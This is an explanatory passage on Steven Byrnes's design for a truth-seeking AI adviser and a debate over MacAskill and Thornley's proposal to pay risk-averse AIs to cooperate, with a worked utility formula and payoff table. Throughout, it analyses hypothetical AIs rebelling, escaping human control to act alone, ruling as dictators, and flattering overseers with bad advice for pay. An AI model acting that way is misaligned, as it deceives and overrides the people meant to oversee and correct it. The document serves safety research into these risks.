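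Byrnes would give the machine modified social instincts and a strong delight in understanding, and let it read every book and website without being able to change anything. It would work out how the world could protect itself from a rogue superintelligence and discuss the options with people. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that would do roughly his own job, but far faster and better. Because it would think about dangerous technologies before anyone built them, it would face fewer unfamiliar situations while its values were still uncertain. But Byrnes believes that philosophical reflection alone might still overturn the machine's picture of the world.

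He likes the design better than the alternatives he has considered, but writes that he hates it and expects it to fail. The machine might be wrong or unable to find an answer. If it is right, people still might not believe it, especially if the best available plan is drastic and unpopular. A record of accurate forecasts would make it more credible. Great powers of persuasion would too, but they would be disastrous if its motives were bad. It might also conclude that it couldn't assess the danger without doing dangerous research.

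An AI adviser's concern for the future would need careful tuning. If it cared too little, it wouldn't focus on what matters, and if it cared too much, it would tire of talking and escape to solve the problem itself. Byrnes has also considered building a machine to act on its own from the start, and he is confident that a capable one could stop rogue AIs. But he expects that it would slip out of human control and rule the world. With luck, it would be a benevolent dictator that eventually handed power to some better process. Such a machine's idea of a good future would have to be almost exactly right, while an adviser's mistakes would matter less as long as people still made the decisions.

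### Paying a cautious machine

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, a reader argued for a method that doesn't depend on the AI being kind, taken from *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. They propose training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, so that the AIs prefer a safe small gain to a risky large one, and then paying them to cooperate. Such an AI would have something to lose by rebelling even if it turned out to have bad goals.

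MacAskill and Thornley suggest a formula for how much the AI should value its wealth:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious the AI is. However rich the AI becomes, u never rises above 1. In their main example α is 0.01, and the AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. Rebelling is therefore worth 0.5. The AI also believes that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. It will cooperate if

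0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which is true when x is more than 100 × ln 51, or a little over $393. Spread over time, this comes to about ten cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe.

No payment is large enough to stop an AI from rebelling if it thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that this may be true of extremely powerful AIs. It proposes making deals with weaker AIs first, paying them to reveal any bad goals and help make their successors safe.

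Byrnes had already argued that a ruthless AI that fears getting caught is still ruthless, and will wait until it has a really good plan. His main reply to the reader was that the payments would encourage flattery. Suppose people ask the AI how to stop a rival's rogue superintelligence, and pay it $500 today if they like the answer. The AI can earn the money by giving bad advice that sounds good, but the superintelligence will later destroy everyone. Good advice would save everyone, but only if people accept it. The table applies MacAskill and Thornley's formula to this example, with an invented 70% chance that people accept the good advice. It assumes that the AI values $500 just as much if it will soon be destroyed.

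| The AI's choice | What it expects | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel | A 50% chance of controlling everything, otherwise nothing | 0.50 |
| Give bad advice that sounds good | $500 for certain, then destruction | 0.99 |
| Give good advice | A 70% chance of $500 and survival, otherwise nothing | about 0.70 |

An AI that cared less about the $500 would be less tempted to flatter, but also harder to buy off. Byrnes adds that, however much it cares about money, the AI will prefer rebelling to giving good advice if a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to accept the advice. He thinks this could easily happen because protecting the world is so hard.

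The reader agreed that Byrnes had found a real flaw, but answered that people should eventually let the AI carry out its plans without asking for approval, which would remove its reason to flatter them. The reader still expected the plan to work unless attacking turned out to be much easier than defending. Byrnes replied that such an AI would have no need to rebel, because people would already have let it act freely. If it ran a hundred copies of itself on a hundred servers, each with its own income, an offer of $500 would mean little to it. It would then be a rogue AI itself, though it might well stop other rogue AIs to protect itself.

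The reader wasn't persuaded, and pointed out that with this formula the AI values an offer the same way however rich it is. Its caution wouldn't fade as its income grew, but it would still have no reason to accept conditions on money it could get elsewhere.

MacAskill and Thornley present caution as an extra safeguard, so a developer could also train a machine with copied social instincts to be cautious. Caution would be most useful early on, while the machine still doubted that it could overpower people. After that, people's safety would depend on what the machine had come to care about.
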